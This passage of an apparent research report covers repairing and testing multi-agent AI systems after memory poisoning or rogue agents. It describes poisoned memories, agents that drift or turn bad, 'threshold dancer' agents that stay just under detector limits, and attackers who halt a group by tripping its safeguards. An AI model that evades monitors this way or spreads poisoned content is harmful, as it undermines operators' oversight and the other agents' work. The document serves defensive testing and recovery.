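$E$ measures how much of the poison the repair removed, $U$ how much useful memory it kept, and $R$ how well it prevented the poison from returning. Doing nothing scores zero because $E$ is zero, and wiping everything scores zero because $U$ is zero. A repair that removes 90% of the poison, keeps 90% of the useful memory and prevents any return scores 0.9.

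Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, with a score of 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing, because the false entries read like ordinary facts. The test favours memorywire's own design, which records the source of each entry, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Deletion by source removed four of the five types of poison, all except "entangled" entries, whose name suggests that they mix false material with good. The method also needs each source to be labelled correctly. If an agent was trustworthy at first and then changed, it will have left good and bad entries under the same name, so the operator also needs to know when it changed.

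Summaries make selective deletion much harder. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with a system that records everything a model could see when it wrote a memory. Forgetting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. Summarising fewer turns at a time therefore lets a later repair erase fewer memories, although it leaves the group with more summaries to store and search.

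*MemSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for poisoned memories, counts a repair as a failure if the harmful meaning survives deletion or if the repair also removes harmless memories. Searching for the original sentence isn't enough to confirm that the harmful meaning is gone, because another agent may have reworded it. The operator should also ask a clean agent questions whose answers the false entry would have changed, and check whether the false answers come back. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), which studies how memory systems handle withdrawn records, cites earlier work describing verified forgetting as an open problem.

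Next, the aggregator can recompute the decisions that used the agent's reports. In the nine-agent example, leaving out the two bad scores would reverse the decision to continue. If the honest agents read the false scores before giving their own, they need to judge the plan again without seeing the old discussion. Decisions that don't depend on the bad material can stand.

A replay cannot recall an email or a leaked password, so the operator has to reverse payments, replace exposed credentials and warn the people affected. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a design that makes some of the repair easier by treating a series of tool calls as one transaction, which the software can undo as a whole if a later step fails. This works for local changes but cannot recall messages that have already been sent.

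There is little research on recovery. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* reviewed, only 27 offered any way to roll back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Nearly all the rollback methods were for single agents. The memorywire test does report measurements, but it covers one memory store rather than a group of agents that keep copying from one another.

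### Contaminated training data

Developers often train new models on records of what earlier agents did. Redwood Research argued in August 2026 that harmful ideas could pass into later models through these records, but it did not show that this has happened.

For an idea to pass from a working group of agents into a later model, the agents' text would have to enter the training data, get past the developer's filters and change the new model's behaviour. The earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 and on subliminal learning make the last two steps plausible, but neither traced an idea through the whole process.

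OpenAI's experience comes closest, because erasing the first message board didn't undo the change in the model trained while the board existed. But that change may have come from training that rewarded the agents for using the board, rather than from the text they left on it.

Excluding a contaminated run's records from training takes little work compared with retraining a model, so it makes sense even if the risk is uncertain. The operator should keep those records for investigators in a separate store that no training program can read. If a model has already learned from them, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* treats the model as one more descendant to roll back, which means restoring an earlier version of the weights and testing it again inside the agent system.

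### Readmitting or replacing the agent

A drifted agent may only need to be reset. One of Rath's proposals is to send work to the more stable agents and reset the drifting ones by clearing their accumulated context and restoring their original prompts. In simulation, the stability index after 200 interactions was 0.84 with this method and 0.67 without it. Adding periodic summaries and examples of early good work raised it to 0.89 but required 23% more computation.

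A compromised agent needs a new container and new keys, and the operator has to close the route the attacker used. Resetting a rogue agent helps if the bad idea came from its context. If it came from the model's weights, a new copy of the same model will have the same problem.

INFA-Guard replaces an attacker with a copy of the least suspicious-looking agent, including that agent's role and memory. This works when every agent answers the same question. In a group of specialists, it could replace a security reviewer with a second planner. If the detector has misjudged the copied agent, the group also gets another bad member. A new agent with the missing role and a clean memory is safer.

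In the model of Wu and colleagues, a recovered agent can be infected again, so a reset agent should return only after the shared memory is clean. At first, the agent can work without write access or a vote while the operator gives it tasks with known answers. Its owner should also be able to see and challenge the evidence against it, especially if the agent was cut off for disagreeing with the majority.

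### What strict control costs

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) tried to measure the downsides of such controls in a simulation called SWARM. Scripted agents, some of them dishonest, propose interactions to one another, and the program estimates the chance that each interaction is beneficial. "Toxicity" is the average estimated chance of harm among accepted interactions, and "welfare" is the agents' total payoff.

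Their main result is that strict control left toxicity at 0.300, the same as with no control, while welfare fell by 40.2%, from 181 to 109. But the two groups differed in more than their controls. The uncontrolled group had five agents, and the strictly controlled one had seven, including an openly adversarial agent and a second opportunist. The payoffs also differed. The controls might have worked, since toxicity was no higher in a group with worse members. However, the controlled group was larger and had bigger gains on offer, so it should have produced more welfare, and the controls could have reduced welfare by more than 40%.

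The tests that changed one control at a time are more informative. One control is a circuit breaker, which temporarily freezes an agent if its running toxicity passes a limit.

| Limit for freezing an agent | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |

Lowering the limit from 0.65 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by about 8% and welfare by 26%. The strictest limit was worse on both measures. It was below the group's average toxicity, so the breaker probably froze many honest agents and left the others with worse partners. In another scenario, with four honest agents and four adversaries, interactions stopped after the early rounds. This suggests an attacker might be able to halt a group just by triggering its safeguards.

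Raising the share of randomly audited interactions from none to half left toxicity at about 0.30 and lowered welfare from 112 to 107. A tax on every interaction reduced welfare without improving safety. But Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their scripted agents couldn't change their behaviour to avoid a penalty, so no audit or tax could have deterred them. Their results are better evidence about freezing agents, because freezing works whether or not an agent responds to incentives.

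### Testing the whole defence

Testing each layer separately can't show whether the layers work together, so the operator should plant bad agents in a copy of the whole system. The copy needs the real roles, memory and tools, with harmless stand-ins for payments and outside services. The bad agents can try to spread a harmless but forbidden action, such as writing a marker to a closed folder, so that each new case is easy to count.

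The operator should plant one bad agent, then several, then a majority (for example, one, three and five in a group of nine). With five, the median and any comparison between peers should fail, so this run tests whether known-answer tasks or a fixed reference stop the group.

Tests should include some agents that turn bad at once and others that do so over hundreds of interactions. In Rath's simulation, drift took a median of 73 interactions to become detectable, so a short test could miss it.

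The tests should include one attacker that knows nothing about the defence and another that has the detector's code and thresholds and can practise against a copy. SWARM includes "threshold dancers", scripted agents that stay just within the limits. Their group had the highest welfare of all seven scenarios (355) but also the highest toxicity (0.353), and it failed the study's safety criteria in every run. An operator who watched only output would have judged the group a success.

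The operator should run each attack against the full defence, then repeat it with one layer switched off at a time: isolation, signature checks, robust aggregation, detection with quarantine, and outside checks. If removing a layer changes nothing, either it adds little or another layer provides the same protection. Switching off both layers together will show which.

Three group compositions, two speeds and two kinds of attacker make 12 attacks. Testing each against six versions of the defence gives 72 combinations, or 2,160 runs at 30 runs each. A combination that never fails in 30 runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%, so the most dangerous combinations should get more runs. Each version also needs runs with no bad agents, to measure how much the defence disrupts normal work.

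| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detection time | steps from the first forbidden action to the first correct flag, and from there to quarantine |
| Spread | agents that took the forbidden action, leaving out the planted ones |
| False alarms | honest agents flagged, blocked or stopped, with and without an attack |
| Lost work | unfinished or delayed tasks, wrong decisions and good memories deleted |

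Averages can hide the worst outcomes. If nine outbreaks die out immediately and the tenth reaches the whole group, the operator needs to see the result of the tenth.

The repair needs its own test. MemSecBench saves the state of the memory just after it is poisoned, then starts two runs from that state, one to see what harm follows and one to try the repair. An operator can do the same with a whole group of agents. After the repair, the agents should keep working long enough to show whether the behaviour returns.

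Behaviour planted in an agent to test the defence can spread by the same routes as a real attack, so the test system should share no memory, keys or package repository with the live one. Records from the test shouldn't enter any model's training data.
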